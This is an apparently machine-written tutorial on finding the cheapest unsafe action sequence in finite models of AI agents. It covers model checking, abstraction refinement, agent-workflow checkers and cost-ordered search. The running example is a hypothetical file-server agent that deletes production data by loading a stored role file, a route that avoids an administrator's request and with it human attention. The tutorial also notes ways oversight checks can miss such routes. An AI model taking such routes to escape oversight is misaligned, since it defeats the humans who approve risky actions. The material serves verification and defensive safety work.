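# Exhaustive search for the cheapest unsafe action sequence in a finite model of an AI system

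## The search problem and a small worked example

An AI agent is a program that chooses an action, such as a steering command or a call to a software tool, observes the result, and chooses again. To check an agent for dangerous behaviour, an analyst can replace the system the agent works in with a finite model, consisting of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the transitions by which actions lead from one state to another. The analyst flags some of the states as unsafe, and a program searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a flagged one. The search is exhaustive up to a given cost once the program has checked every sequence up to that cost or has a sound argument for skipping it. If the program finds no unsafe sequence, this proves that the model contains none up to that cost, but does not yet prove the same for the system it represents.

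Much of the current interest comes from agents whose behaviour is trained rather than programmed. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a neural network can act unsafely under rare conditions and that testing alone cannot rule this out. For agents built on large language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. Yet such agents can take irreversible steps, such as making an unauthorised payment.

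### Origins

The oldest part of this search is the shortest path problem, which is to find the shortest route between two places in a network of links. Schrijver (2012) recounts in *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem* that methods from around 1950 gave every link the same length, and so counted steps. Moore, of Bell Laboratories, found his method for the route with the fewest links after a visitor asked why Claude Shannon's maze-solving machine did not always take the shortest way. Dijkstra's 1959 method works for links of any non-negative length. Model checking began in 1981, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently proposed verifying a design by searching the finite graph of its states. Earlier researchers had written proofs by hand. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis stress the value of the counterexample,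 a run that shows how a faulty design fails. An unsafe action sequence is such a counterexample. The procedure in Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* takes time proportional to the size of the state graph.

AI planning, the study of how to compute action sequences that achieve a goal, supplied a compact way to write such graphs, as a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. Security researchers use the same form in attack graphs, which map the ways an intruder could combine known weaknesses in a computer network. According to Hoffmann's *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015), Phillips and Swiler introduced attack graphs in 1998. Since 2010, the company Core Security has used a planner commercially to find such attacks before an intruder does. Hoffmann also shows that in the simplest attack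 models, the best plan for taking over one target machine is a shortest path through a graph of the network.

### The finite model and its two questions

Formally, a finite model is a tuple M = (S, A, T, s₀, F, c), where

- S is a finite set of states;
- A is a finite set of actions;
- T is the set of transitions, triples (s, a, s′), each of which means that action a, taken in state s, can lead to state s′;
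- s₀ is the start state;
- F is the set of flagged states, a subset of S;
- c assigns each action a non-negative cost c(a).

An unsafe sequence is a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ whose transitions can lead from s₀ to a state in F. Its cost is the sum c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ). Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, use the same parts, except the costs, in their search for accidents between workers and robots. They note that a user can easily state a condition such as "no collision with the robot" but does not know in advance which states violate it. In practice, F is usually a test that the program applies to each state it reaches.

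The minimum-cost problem is to find C\*, the least cost of any unsafe sequence, which is infinite if no unsafe sequence exists. A model with loops has infinitely many sequences, but the minimum still exists because cutting a loop out of an unsafe sequence leaves an unsafe sequence that costs no more. The search therefore only needs to consider sequences that never repeat a state, and there are finitely many of these.

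The narrower, bounded-cost question is whether any unsafe sequence costs at most B. It suits cases where B is somebody's budget, and Hoffmann suggests describing different kinds of attackers by such budgets. Knowing the minimum cost C\* answers the bounded question for every B. If all costs are whole numbers, a "yes" at B and a "no" at B − 1 mean that C\* = B.

A search on the bounded question can end in three ways:

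- It returns an unsafe sequence that costs at most B. Anyone can check the sequence by replaying it in the model.
- It proves that no such sequence exists.
- It runs out of time or memory before it finishes. Then it has proved nothing about B, however many states it has visited.

People easily confuse an unfinished search with a proof of absence, because neither finds a goal. The algorithms in *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) distinguish the two by giving each round of search a cost limit and a budget of expansions, the steps in which the program lists a state's successors. If a round finishes within its budget without finding a goal, there is no goal within the cost limit. If the budget runs out first, we learn only that it was too small. A sequence found within the cost limit settles the bounded question, but it may not be the cheapest unless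 the search has also ruled out all cheaper ones.

### A maintenance agent with six actions

Suppose a software agent maintains a company's file servers. One directory holds the production data that the company's live service depends on. The agent can delete from this directory only if it has write permission and the retention lock, a setting that blocks deletion, is off. It can get permission by asking an administrator, who always agrees in this model. It can also load a stored role file, which lists access rights from an earlier job, and then apply it.

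| Action | Available when | Effect | Unit cost | Cost with a dear request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enter | the agent is outside the production directory | the agent is inside | 1 | 1 |
| unlock | the agent is inside and the lock is on | the lock is off | 1 | 1 |
| ask | the agent lacks write permission | the agent has permission | 1 | 6 |
| load | the role file is not in memory | the role file is in memory | 1 | 1 |
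| apply | the role file is in memory and the agent lacks permission | the agent has permission | 1 | 1 |
| delete | the agent is inside, the lock is off and the agent has permission | the production data are gone (flagged) | 1 | 1 |

An action is available only in states where it would change something. A run ends when the agent deletes, and the agent may stop at any point before that.

The model has 14 reachable states. Directory and lock allow three combinations: outside with the lock on, inside with the lock on, and inside with the lock off. The agent either has write permission or doesn't, and the role file either is in memory or isn't, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 unflagged states. The agent can delete in two of these, one with the role file in memory and one without, and each leads to its own flagged state. Five independent yes-or-no facts (inside, unlocked, permitted, loaded, deleted)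 would give 32 combinations, but 18 of them never occur because, for instance, the agent cannot take the lock off from outside.

At unit cost, where every action costs 1, the cheapest unsafe sequence has four actions: enter, unlock, ask, delete. Two reorderings have the same cost, because the agent can ask at any point before it deletes. No shorter sequence is unsafe, because deleting requires entry, an open lock and write permission, and no single action provides two of these, so at least three actions must come before delete. The answer to the bounded question is therefore "no" for B = 3 and "yes" for B = 4.

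If ask instead costs 6, perhaps because a request brings the plan to a human's attention, and every other action still costs 1, the four-action sequence costs 9. The cheapest unsafe sequence is now enter, unlock, load, apply, delete, which has five actions and costs 5. By an argument like the one for unit costs, no unsafe sequence can cost less, because permission now costs at least 2 (load and apply) and entering, unlocking and deleting cost 1 each. A search with B = 4 therefore finds no unsafe sequence, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no" although the states and transitions are the same.

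The model is small enough to list every unsafe sequence. There are 21: 3 orderings that use ask alone, 6 that use load and apply, and 12 in which the agent asks and also loads the role file unnecessarily. Each of these 12 has a total cost of 5 when every action costs 1, and 10 with the higher request cost.

The example stays simple because no action takes anything away from the agent; the lock never goes back on and permission never lapses. Hoffmann calls such actions monotonic and reports that attack models widely assume them, since an intruder who has a password or an access right does not typically lose it. The assumption is more doubtful for a real maintenance agent, because an administrator may well revoke a permission. Dropping it would introduce loops, whereas no run in this example has more than five actions.

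### Any controller, this policy, and how likely

A search for unsafe sequences directly answers only one of three questions one might ask about the maintenance agent.

The controller question is whether any way of choosing actions could reach a flagged state. In the example, the four-action sequence proves that one can. In the logic that Emerson describes in *Model Checking*, this means that a bad state is possible, as opposed to inevitable. Deleting the data is not inevitable in the example because the agent may stop. If it had to keep acting, it would delete the data within five actions, whatever it chose.

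The policy question concerns one particular agent and its policy, the rule, often a neural network, by which it chooses its next action. Suppose the maintenance agent's policy is to enter, unlock, read some files and stop, without seeking write permission (the model leaves out reading because it changes nothing in the model). Then this agent cannot reach a flagged state, although the answer to the controller question is still yes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) addresses the policy question by dividing the state space into cells and giving each cell a 1 if following a fixed network from there might lead to an unsafe cell, and a 0 otherwise. Dantas and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether a single plan that an agent has already produced satisfies a safety property.

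The likelihood question is how likely the agent is to reach a flagged state. For example, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) computes the maximum probability that an aircraft using a neural network for collision avoidance has a near mid-air collision.

If the answer to the controller question is "no", no sequence of actions reaches a flagged state, so no policy can reach one and the probability is zero. A "no" for one policy doesn't rule out an unsafe sequence, and it may not hold for the same agent after further training. A "yes" to the controller question is no evidence that the agent at hand would ever take the unsafe route. This is the main reason to check which question a reported result answers. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes work by Vinzent and colleagues that built an abstract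 state space for a given policy and compared it with the standard construction, which ignores the policy. The policy-specific construction did better at verifying that policy, but its verdicts do not apply to other policies.

A single test run that ends in a flagged state shows that the answer to both the controller question and the policy question is "yes". Clean runs cannot settle the controller question, because they show only what one agent chose to do. They could settle the policy question if the agent, its start state and its surroundings never varied, in which case one complete run would be enough. With real agents, something usually does vary, and then no number of clean runs can rule out a rare unsafe one. An agent that deletes production data in one of every 2,000 independent runs on average has about a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an incident.

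Huck and colleagues tested the controller question with a simulated worker in the controller's place. They built a safety flaw into each of three versions of a simulated robot cell, so that each had at least one unsafe sequence. The worker had 30 possible movements and made eight per episode, which allows about 656 billion sequences. Each test run had 200 episodes. When the worker chose movements at random, it ran into the hazard in only 3 of 10 test runs in two of the versions, and in 8 of 10 in the third. The remaining runs found no hazard, although the cell was known to be dangerous. A guided search that steered the worker towards risky situations found the hazard in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, but it still missed some hazards. Huck and colleagues state that their method can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee safety.

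## Building the finite model and carrying its results back to the real system

The maintenance agent's model has 14 states because its author chose to track only five yes-or-no facts. Real file servers have far more states, since any difference in a file name, a log entry or the wording of a request to an administrator makes a different state. A proof about the model also holds for the real servers only if leaving out these details cannot hide a sequence of actions that leads to the harm.

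### Facts, action types and flagged states

The usual method is predicate abstraction. The modeler chooses a finite list of statements about the real system, each true or false at any moment, and maps two real states to the same model state if every statement has the same truth value in both. Such a many-to-one map is called an abstraction. With k statements, the model has at most 2ᵏ states.

One way to choose the statements is to work backwards from the harm. In the example, the harm gives the statement *deleted*, and the conditions for deleting give *inside*, *unlocked* and *permitted*. The role file is a second way to get permission, so the author also includes *loaded*. The author leaves out file names, the time of day and anything else that doesn't affect these five.

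The author then groups tool calls into action types. An agent can remove production data with a shell command or through a storage interface, and each call can take thousands of different arguments, but all these calls become the single action *delete*. A call that changes none of the five facts, such as reading a file, needs no action in the model. If a script may or may not touch production data, depending on a setting outside the model, the model needs both outcomes as two transitions from the same state.

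For preconditions and effects, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the form that AI planners commonly use. A state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action a has three sets: pre(a), the facts that must hold beforehand; add(a), the facts that become true; and del(a), the facts that become false. Taking a in state s leads to

γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

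Preconditions in this form can only require that facts hold, so the model needs a separate fact, locked, as well as unlocked. The action unlock has pre = {inside, locked}, add = {unlocked} and del = {locked}. The action delete has pre = {inside, unlocked, permitted}, add = {deleted} and del = {}.

Finally, the model's author flags the unsafe states, here all those that contain the fact *deleted*. If the facts are too coarse to separate safe situations from unsafe ones within a model state, the author should flag the whole state. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) applies this rule to agents that learn by trial and error, including in environments with continuous states. Its program divides the environment into boxes. Every unsafe state that the agent has met must lie in an unsafe box, which may also contain safe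 states. When the agent finds an unsafe state in a box marked safe, the program splits the box.

### Turning a rule about order into a state

Some safety rules concern the order of events. Suppose the company allows the agent to delete production data only after an administrator has approved. The five facts cannot express this rule. The sequences "enter, unlock, ask, load" and "enter, unlock, load, apply" lead to the same model state, in which the agent is inside, the lock is off, the agent has permission and the role file is in memory. But the rule allows deletion after the first sequence, which includes ask, and forbids it after the second, which uses apply instead.

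The remedy is a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the actions one by one and stores only what is needed to check the rule. For "approval before deletion" it has three states: *waiting*, *approved* and *broken*. It starts in *waiting* and stays there until it reads `ask`, which moves it to *approved*, or `delete`, which moves it to *broken*. It never leaves either of those two states.

The author then takes the product of the model and the automaton, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. The product has a transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a if the model has the transition (s, a, s′) and the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads a. Each transition keeps its cost from the model, and the flagged states are now the pairs in which q is broken. Breaking the rule now means reaching a flagged state, so the search does not have to change.

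With 14 model states and 3 automaton states, the product could have 42 states, but only 18 are reachable. Of the 21 sequences that delete the data, 15 include the ask action and no longer count as unsafe. The other 6 get permission through the role file, and each has a total cost of 5 whether or not the request has a high cost. When every action has a cost of 1, the cheapest violation therefore has five actions instead of four.

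### When an empty search holds for the real system

Let the real system have a start state r₀, a set U of unsafe states, and transitions (r, u, r′), in which a tool call u with cost k(u) leads from r to r′. It may have infinitely many states. Let α be the abstraction, which maps each real state to a model state. A negative result carries over if three conditions hold:

- the start states match, so α(r₀) = s₀;
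- for every real transition (r, u, r′), the model has a transition (α(r), a, α(r′)) with c(a) ≤ k(u), unless α(r) = α(r′), in which case the call changes nothing in the model and needs no counterpart;
- for every unsafe real state r in U, the model state α(r) is in F.

Under these conditions, the model's cheapest unsafe sequence costs no more than the real system's. To prove this, take any real unsafe sequence u₁, …, uₙ, passing through states r₀, r₁, …, rₙ and ending in U. The model starts in α(r₀). At each step i, it either moves from α(rᵢ₋₁) to α(rᵢ) at a cost of at most k(uᵢ), or is already in α(rᵢ) and stays there at no cost. After step n it is in α(rₙ), a flagged state, at a total cost of at most k(u₁) + … + k(uₙ). So every real unsafe sequence has a counterpart in the model that costs no more.

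Suppose an exhaustive search of the model finds no unsafe sequence of cost at most B. Then the real system has none either, because any such sequence would have an unsafe counterpart in the model, also of cost at most B, and the search would have found it.

The condition on costs matters when an author groups several tool calls into one action. If the agent can ask an administrator through a ticket that costs 6 or a chat message that costs 2, the action *ask* must cost 2 in the model. A higher cost could make the result false, and a lower one would only weaken it.

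Saribatur and Eiter (2018), in *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies*, prove a similar guarantee for models in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which each solution of a program can describe one possible run. When their method drops a fact, any rule that depended on it becomes optional, so its conclusion may or may not hold. The smaller program therefore keeps every original run and adds some that the original lacks. If a constraint mentions a dropped fact, the method removes the whole constraint. For example, dropping the fact about the lock also removes the constraint "the agent cannot delete while the lock is on", so the agent in the smaller model can delete whether or not the lock is on. Removing only the words about the lock would leave "the agent cannot delete", and the smaller model would then have no unsafe sequence.

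Merging values also requires care. If a model treats all folders on a server as one, it can't determine whether two folders are the same, so it must include both outcomes of any rule that depends on this. Merging makes the search much smaller, which matters because even simple systems can have many states. In one example, a robot looks for a missing person on a grid with obstacles in unknown places, and a 10 × 10 grid already has more than 2¹⁰⁰ states.

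The proof fails if the model lacks a transition that the real system has. Suppose the author builds the maintenance model from logs in which the agent always got permission by asking. The model then lacks the load and apply transitions. With the expensive request, its cheapest unsafe sequence costs 9, so a search with B = 8 finds nothing, although the real agent could delete the data at a cost of 5. Extra transitions can cause false alarms, but they cannot make the search miss a real unsafe sequence.

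Ji and Filieri's program estimates its model's transitions from recorded runs and at first assumes that the whole environment is safe, so a search of the model could not prove that an environment has no unsafe sequence. This is acceptable for their purpose, which is to build small simulations of dangers the agent has already met so that it can practise avoiding them. In preliminary experiments, their agents committed on average 40.3% fewer safety violations than agents using standard learning algorithms.

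### The example without its lock

We can see what a coarser model loses by treating the 14-state model as the real system and removing the retention lock from it. The unlock action then has no effect and is no longer needed, and the delete action requires only being inside the directory with write permission.

| | With the lock | Without the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 14 | 10 |
| Cheapest unsafe sequence at unit cost | enter, unlock, ask, delete (cost 4) | enter, ask, delete (cost 3) |
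| Cheapest unsafe sequence with a dear request | enter, unlock, load, apply, delete (cost 5) | enter, load, apply, delete (cost 4) |

The smaller model satisfies all three conditions, so its minimum cost for an unsafe sequence can be too low but never too high. With the higher-cost request, a search of the smaller model with B = 3 finds nothing, which proves that the 14-state model has no unsafe sequence of cost 3 or less. With B = 4, the search returns enter, load, apply, delete. This sequence is spurious, because in the 14-state model the lock is still on after apply and the agent cannot delete. The 14-state model has no unsafe sequence of cost 4 or less either, but a search of the smaller model cannot prove this.

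### Using a spurious sequence to refine the model

A spurious sequence also reveals which detail the model lacks. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, turned this into an automatic procedure. For a search with a cost bound, it runs as follows:

1. Build a coarse model that satisfies the three conditions.
2. Search it for an unsafe sequence within the bound. If there is none, stop, because the real system has none either.
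3. Replay the sequence in the real system, or in a detailed description of it. If it works there, stop and report it.
4. If it fails, split the model state in which it got stuck, and search again.

The conference paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) reports competitive results in experiments that included a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, far too many to list.

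*Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009) gives an exact test for a spurious path. The program begins with a set containing only the real start state. At each step, it finds the successors of the states in the current set and keeps those that belong to the next model state on the path. The path is spurious exactly when one of these sets is empty. For the path enter, load, apply, delete, the set after apply contains one state, in which the agent is inside with permission, the role file is in memory and the lock is on. The agent cannot delete from that state, so the next set is empty. The smaller model had merged this state with one that differs only in that the lock is off. The agent can delete from that other state, but the real system never reaches it along this path. The model must track the lock to tell the two states apart. Once the lock is added back, a search with B =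 4 finds no unsafe sequence, and the procedure ends with a proof that the smaller model could not provide.

Splitting only the state in which the replay got stuck can take several rounds. When every action has cost 1, the spurious sequence is enter, ask, delete, and the replay gets stuck after ask. If the program splits only that state by whether the lock is on, the state before it (inside, without permission) still merges "lock on" with "lock off", so ask can still lead to the half in which the lock is off. The same three actions are therefore still unsafe in the refined model, and it takes a second split to remove the sequence. Restoring the lock throughout the model takes one round but may add distinctions that aren't needed for any proof. Finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard when states consist of many variables, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and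 programs rely on rules of thumb.

They can find the missing fact by Craig interpolation, as *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains. The steps that succeeded in the replay translate into one logical formula and the step that failed into another, and the two formulas contradict each other. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the first formula, contradicts the second, and uses only symbols that appear in both. In the example, "the lock is on" is an interpolant.

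It also helps to check the cheapest sequence first. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves that a procedure that always takes the shortest sequence eventually finds a real one if any exists. Every refined model still satisfies the three conditions, so its minimum cost never exceeds the real minimum (heuristic search uses the same lower bound). If the model's cheapest sequence also works in the real system at the same cost, that cost is therefore the real minimum. However, if the real system has infinitely many states and no unsafe sequence, the procedure may keep splitting forever.

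For a software agent, step 3 could take place in a sandboxed copy of the servers. A failed replay there proves that the sequence is spurious only if the copy responds the same way every time. If an administrator might refuse one day and agree the next, a sequence that fails once could still work later.

### Models extracted from an agent's code

Some agents come with a finite graph. In the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, developers divide an agent's work into steps, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human review, and specify which steps can follow which. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) present a program that reads this graph directly from the framework's objects. They estimate that a hand-written model of an eight-step email workflow takes about 60 lines in the language of SPIN, a standard model checker.

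Agentproof checks for structural defects, such as a step with no way onward or an exit that no path reaches. It also translates rules about order into automata and searches the product of graph and automaton breadth-first, checking shorter paths before longer ones. Xavier and colleagues prove that if this search finds no violation, no run of the workflow breaks the rule. This is a case of the transfer result in which the only fact is the agent's current step. It holds because every run follows the edges of the graph, whatever the language model outputs.

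Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they had written themselves. Five of these (27%) had structural defects, but they had included defects on purpose, so the figure is not an estimate of how common defects are in practice. Ten workflows (55%) broke a human-approval rule, which required only that the graph contain a human step somewhere. They concede that some of the ten do low-risk work that may not need one. A stricter check, that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step, is optional. The product search also found an email draft with no human review after it, a violation that ten random simulated runs of each workflow had missed.

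Agentproof ran its structural checks on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps in about 105 milliseconds. That time does not include the search for broken rules, which the team ran only on products of up to 24 states, so it is not evidence of how that search performs on large workflows.

A rule can also be weaker than its wording suggests. One of the team's examples requires that approval follow a deployment, which puts the approval after the risky step. The automaton for such a rule registers a violation only when a second deployment comes before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval passes. For "approval before deletion", the stricter check on human steps is a better fit.

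The graph leaves out data values and the text that the language model produces. Leaving out data values mostly causes false alarms, because Agentproof treats every branch as possible even if the condition for taking it can never hold. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. Leaving out the model's text is more serious because it can hide unsafe actions. If a workflow has a general tool for shell commands, the language model can use it to delete production data, but the automaton checks only the tool's name, so a rule against the delete tool does not catch the deletion. An unsafe real state then corresponds to an unflagged state in the finite model, and the transfer result no longer applies. Agentproof can also misidentify human steps in LangGraph because it looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so a step called "humanize_text" would count as human oversight.

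A passing check also doesn't cover a workflow that changes its own graph while it runs. Dantas and colleagues see a wider limit, since most deployed agents plan as they go and have no fixed graph to extract.

### Models written by language models

When there is no graph to extract, a language model can write the finite model from a description in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the field's bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual notation for planning problems, preserved the meaning of the original description.

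The figures are two language models' scores in the *Planetarium* study. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2%, the best in the study, after Zuo and colleagues had trained it on the task. Each model received a description of a puzzle, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, along with definitions of the actions, and had to write the start state and the goal. A program then checked whether the result described the same problem as the correct version, allowing for different names. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were readable as PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but most described the wrong problem.

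The percentages are a poor guide to how often a language model would get a safety model wrong. Many of the errors came from declaring object types that the given definitions did not include. This mistake is closer to a slip of notation than to a misunderstanding, and scores rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored it. However, the task left out preconditions and effects, which the transfer result depends on most. The study also used language models from 2024, and newer ones do better at related tasks.

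Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 translate plans into models for a model checker, which judged whether each plan was valid. GPT-5 wrote a true-or-false variable for each fact, set the start state, turned preconditions and effects into transitions, and added a variable that kept the steps in order. The verdicts were right in 95.89% of the cases that the checker could process, or about 89% of all cases if the 6.87% of outputs that were unusable count as failures. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, without a formal model, it was right in 99.59% of cases. The researchers also found several models that passed the check but did not fully capture what the plan intended, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the model is correct.

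Such errors are harder to notice in a safety search than in ordinary planning. A planner's user has reason to suspect the model after getting no plan, or one that fails in practice, but in a safety search everyone hopes to find nothing. Suppose a language model writes the test for flagged states in the maintenance example as "deleted and locked". Deleting requires an open lock, and the lock never goes back on, so no reachable state meets the test and the search finds nothing at any bound. An analyst can catch this by replaying a sequence known to be harmful, such as enter, unlock, ask, delete, and checking that it ends in a flagged state. Replaying recorded runs tests the finite model's transitions in the same way, though only those the agent has already used.

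## Searching state by state in order of cost

Breadth-first search is the simplest way to search a finite model exhaustively. The program finds every state that the agent can reach with one action, then every new state it can reach with two, and so on. The program stores each state it finds and ignores later arrivals at it, because the first arrival used the fewest actions. If every action costs 1, the first arrival was also the cheapest.

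When each action costs 1, the layers for the maintenance agent contain 1, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 states. In the table, "unlocked" implies that the agent is inside the directory.

| Actions taken | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | start |
| 1 | inside; permitted; loaded |
| 2 | unlocked; inside and permitted; inside and loaded; permitted and loaded |
| 3 | unlocked and permitted; unlocked and loaded; inside, permitted and loaded |
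| 4 | deleted, without the role file; unlocked, permitted and loaded |
| 5 | deleted, with the role file in memory |

The first flagged state appears after four actions, at the end of the sequence enter, unlock, ask, delete. None of the 11 states in the earlier layers is flagged, so no unsafe sequence has three actions or fewer. The search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and the program must store every state it has reached.

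### Dijkstra's algorithm

If a request costs 6, breadth-first search still returns the four-action sequence, which now costs 9, and misses the five-action sequence that costs 5. Dijkstra's algorithm instead expands states in order of cost. It keeps a queue of states reached but not yet expanded, each with a value g(s), the cost of the lowest-cost route to s found so far. At each step it removes the state with the lowest g, lists its successors, and lowers the g of any successor it can now reach at lower cost.

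In the example, the program expands one state at cost 0, two at cost 1, three at cost 2, two at cost 3 and one at cost 4. In the last of these nine states, the lock is off and the agent has permission through the role file, so delete leads to a flagged state with g = 5. The program removes the flagged state from the queue next and stops. Three states that the agent can reach only by asking are still in the queue, at costs 6, 7 and 8.

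The minimum cost is 5. Any other unsafe sequence has a first state that the program has not expanded, and that state is in the queue. Its g is at least 5, because the program always removes the state with the lowest g, and the sequence's actions up to that state cost at least g. The remaining actions cannot have negative cost, so the whole sequence costs at least 5.

The program must not stop as soon as it generates a flagged state. Suppose the agent had another action, wipe, that cost 5 and destroyed the data from inside the directory regardless of the lock and permissions. The program would generate a flagged state at cost 6 as soon as it expanded the state "inside", before it had found the sequence that costs 5.

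The argument fails if costs can be negative, because the rest of a sequence could then lower its total. Suppose that after asking, the agent could close the request once for a refund of 5, an action with cost −5. The sequence enter, unlock, ask, close, delete would cost 4. Dijkstra's algorithm would still return 5, because it would remove the flagged state before expanding any state beyond the request. If the agent could collect the refund repeatedly, there would be no minimum.

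### A* and admissible heuristics

Dijkstra's algorithm ignores how much a state still has to spend to reach a flagged one. A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, adds an estimate of this remaining cost, called a heuristic and written h(s). It always removes the state with the lowest

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Let h\*(s) be the lowest cost from s to a flagged state, or infinity if none can be reached. The heuristic is admissible if h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state s. Then f(s) is a lower bound on the cost of any unsafe sequence that continues from the route found to s, and the proof for Dijkstra's algorithm works with f in place of g. With h = 0 everywhere, A\* is Dijkstra's algorithm.

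A heuristic is consistent if it is zero in flagged states and no action lowers the estimate by more than the action costs, that is, h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every transition (s, a, s′). Every consistent heuristic is admissible. With a consistent heuristic, f never falls along a route, so A\* expands each state at most once. With an admissible but inconsistent heuristic, A\* may expand a state, find a cheaper route to it later, and have to expand it again. Helmert and colleagues point out that the number of expansions can then grow exponentially with the number of states.

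### Heuristics from smaller models

Let h(s) be the remaining cost from s in a smaller model, the version of the example without the retention lock. This heuristic is consistent. It is also admissible, because every unsafe sequence has a counterpart in the smaller model that costs no more. The same reasoning explains why a negative result carries over from a model to the real system.

When a request costs 6, the lock-free model gives h = 4 at the start, where the true remaining cost is 5. Six states have f = 4, all with the lock still on. A\* expands these six, then one to three states with f = 5, depending on how it breaks ties. It then removes the flagged state, having made seven to nine expansions, compared with nine for Dijkstra's algorithm.

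Programs usually compute such distances once, by searching the smaller model backwards from its goal, and store them in a table called a pattern database. With several tables, taking the largest value for each state is always admissible. Adding the values gives a stronger estimate, but this works only if no action counts twice. In the example, a second heuristic could count only the unlock action, giving 1 while the lock is on and 0 afterwards. The lock-free model has no unlock action, so the sum is admissible, and it happens to equal the true remaining cost in every state. If the second heuristic also counted delete, the sum at the start would be 6, more than the true cost of 5.

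Wang (2026), in *An Exact 93-Move Solution to a Nonlocal Crystal-Exchange Puzzle*, applied this kind of addition to a problem with billions of states. The player moves on an 11 × 11 board by choosing a direction and swapping places with the nearest of 16 crystals in that direction, or taking one step if there is none. The exit is open only while all the crystals are on their targets. Wang assigned each move to exactly one of two classes. A table of distances on a compressed 7 × 7 board showed that at least 65 moves of one class were needed from the start, and a separate argument showed that at least 10 of the other were needed. Together these gave a valid lower bound of 75 moves, and the shortest solution turned out to take 93.

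### Searching within a bound

All of these methods fit the bounded-cost question with one addition. The program discards a state as soon as g + h exceeds B:

```
bounded_search(B):
    if h(s0) > B: return "no unsafe sequence within B"
    g[s0] = 0
    queue = {s0}
    while queue is not empty:
        remove the state s with the smallest key(s)
        if s is flagged: return the sequence that led to s
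        for each transition (s, a, t):
            new = g[s] + c(a)
            if new + h(t) > B: skip this transition
            if t is new, or new < g[t]:
                g[t] = new
                previous[t] = (s, a)
                put t in the queue
    return "no unsafe sequence within B"
```

With g as the key, the search is Dijkstra's algorithm with a bound, and with g + h it is A\*. With any other key, the search still answers the bounded question correctly, but the first sequence it returns may not be the cheapest. A program that hits a time or memory limit must exit the loop with a different message, because it has not emptied the queue.

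An empty queue proves that no unsafe sequence has cost at most B, but only if h is admissible. Suppose an unsafe sequence of cost L ≤ B exists. At each state along it, the cost so far plus an admissible h is at most L, so the program never discards the sequence for exceeding B. The program may ignore a route to a state it has already reached, but the earlier route had no higher cost, and the rest of the sequence can still be followed from that state. The program therefore reaches a flagged state before the queue is empty.

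The model built from incomplete logs, which lacks the load and apply transitions, gives an inadmissible heuristic. When a request costs 6, the heuristic estimates the remaining cost from the start state as 9, so a search with B = 5 discards that state immediately and misses the sequence that costs 5.

The lock-free model is more useful as a heuristic than as a replacement for the full model. Searching it by itself with B = 4 produced the spurious sequence enter, load, apply, delete. When the program searches the 14-state model and uses the lock-free model only to compute h, it expands the six states with f = 4, discards all their other successors, and proves that no unsafe sequence costs 4 or less. The same proof takes nine expansions with h = 0. It takes none with the sum of the two heuristics, because the estimate at the start is already 5.

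### Finding any sequence within the bound

An analyst who only wants to know whether any attack fits a budget doesn't need to find the cheapest one. In *Potential Search*, Stern, Puzis and Felner (2011) study the separate problem of finding a solution with cost at most B as quickly as possible. They define a state's potential as the probability that it lies on such a solution, and their algorithm always expands the state with the highest potential.

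The program can't calculate this probability, but it can often rank states by it. Suppose the true remaining cost is h multiplied by a random factor X, drawn from the same distribution for every state. A state leads to a solution within the bound if h·X ≤ B − g, that is, if X ≤ (B − g)/h. This is most likely where (B − g)/h is largest, so the program expands the state with the smallest

h(s) / (B − g(s)).

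If the heuristic instead falls short by a random amount that is added to h, the same reasoning gives the order of A\*.

Stern and colleagues illustrate the difference with a budget of 120 and two states to choose from. One has g = 100 and h = 3, and the other has g = 10 and h = 90. A\* expands the second because its f is 100, compared with 103 for the first. Potential search expands the first because its ratio is 3/20, compared with 90/110 for the second. The first state is probably close to a goal, and its f of 103 is well within the budget. In the maintenance example with B = 9 and the lock-free heuristic, potential search directly reaches a flagged state by a route of cost 5, after only five expansions.

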